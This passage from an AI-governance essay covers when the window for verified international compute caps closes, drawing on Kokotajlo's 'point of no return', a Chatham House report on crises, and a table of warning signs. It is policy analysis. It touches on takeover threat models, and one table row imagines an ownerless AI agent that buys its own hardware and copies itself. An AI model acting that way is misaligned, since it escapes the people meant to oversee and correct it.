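In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which could come years before any AI holds power. In one of his examples, a company has safely contained a dangerous AI, but rivals are about to build their own and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, AI is so profitable that nobody can win political support for slowing it down. In the third, persuasive AI has made public debate so partisan that governments can't take the risk seriously.

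By this definition, different people have different points of no return. A researcher might lose all influence over AI policy while a president could still order a halt. The date also depends on how large a loss counts as "significant". Kokotajlo accepts that influence may fade over several years and may already be fading, which would make any single date an approximation.

A definite end makes more sense for a verified cap, because an agreement needs both countries to accept it, and at any given time each country either accepts it or doesn't. The public's influence over its own government is better described as eroding gradually, because a society can lose half of that influence without crossing any threshold.

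### What a crisis could reopen

A window that looks shut may also open again. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that agreement on AI is close to impossible under present conditions but that a crisis could change this. The crisis might be a financial collapse, a mistake by autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system. It would make inaction look worse than cooperation and weaken the people who normally block change.

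Their examples of crises that led to reform include the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which brought safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which brought stricter international rules for banks. They warn that not every crisis produces reform and that the opportunity passes as attention moves elsewhere. Reforms went best where institutions and monitoring already existed, while the response to COVID-19 was disjointed. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, and set up back channels and shutdown procedures.

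Chernobyl also shows that a crisis can produce some agreements much faster than others. Within five months of the accident, governments had adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt one on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994. A comparable AI crisis might quickly produce a working channel for reporting incidents, but a verified cap would take much longer.

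A crisis could reverse some of the political losses by changing what governments want, but it could reverse few of the physical ones, because it can't bring back released weights or reveal where smuggled chips are. It might also make relations worse, for example if one country blamed the other for an accident.

Fear doesn't always help either. If a crisis in Gan's model raised the perceived risk of a race from 40% to 50% and changed nothing else, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 to 4.9 months, and the agreement could last until about month 28. But at 55%, a race would look worse than waiting while the rival advanced, so neither country would believe that the other would respond to cheating, and the agreement would collapse.

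If Wilkinson and colleagues are right, that is a reason to prepare early rather than wait for a crisis. The measures they recommend overlap with Barnett's, and a government that had lost track of its chips would have little to offer when the opportunity came.

### A threshold for each sign

The table gives a suggested threshold for each sign, based on the cases and calculations so far. No government has adopted any of these thresholds. The reversibility ratings follow Barnett's where he gives them. Two of the three losses that are almost impossible to reverse would probably become known only after they had happened.

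| Sign | How it closes the window | Can anyone reverse it? | Candidate threshold | Seen before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap copies of frontier capability | Suddenly, with each release | Almost impossible | A downloadable model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon | Before, if a closed model shows the ability first |
| Weaker control over chips: hidden stocks | Gradually | Difficult | One owner has enough hidden chips for a banned run (about 320 H100s under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 320,000 under 10²⁷) | After; someone has probably passed the lower figure already |
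| Weaker control over chips: new factories | Gradually | Difficult | More chip and memory factories than inspectors can watch | Before, because factories take years to build |
| Cheaper training | Gradually, with occasional jumps | Almost impossible | A dangerous capability costs less compute than the cap allows | Usually after, when someone trains the model |
| Working AI agents | Suddenly | Almost impossible if the agents are dangerous | An agent without an owner pays for its own hardware and copies itself | After, unless tests before release reveal the ability |
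| Economic dependence | Gradually | Difficult | Thirty days without AI would cost about 8% of output | Before, if governments run drills |
| Hardening rivalry | Either way | Reversible, except perhaps a war | A major power bars foreign inspectors by law on any terms, or war breaks out | As it happens |
| Growing number of actors | Gradually | Difficult | A country outside the agreement can train a banned model alone | Before, if its chips are on record |
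| Shrinking response window | Gradually, with a sharp end | Partly, through cheaper monitoring or fewer new chips | A cheat could catch up before the other side can afford to detect it (6.89 months in Gan's example) | Before in theory, but only with inputs that nobody has measured |
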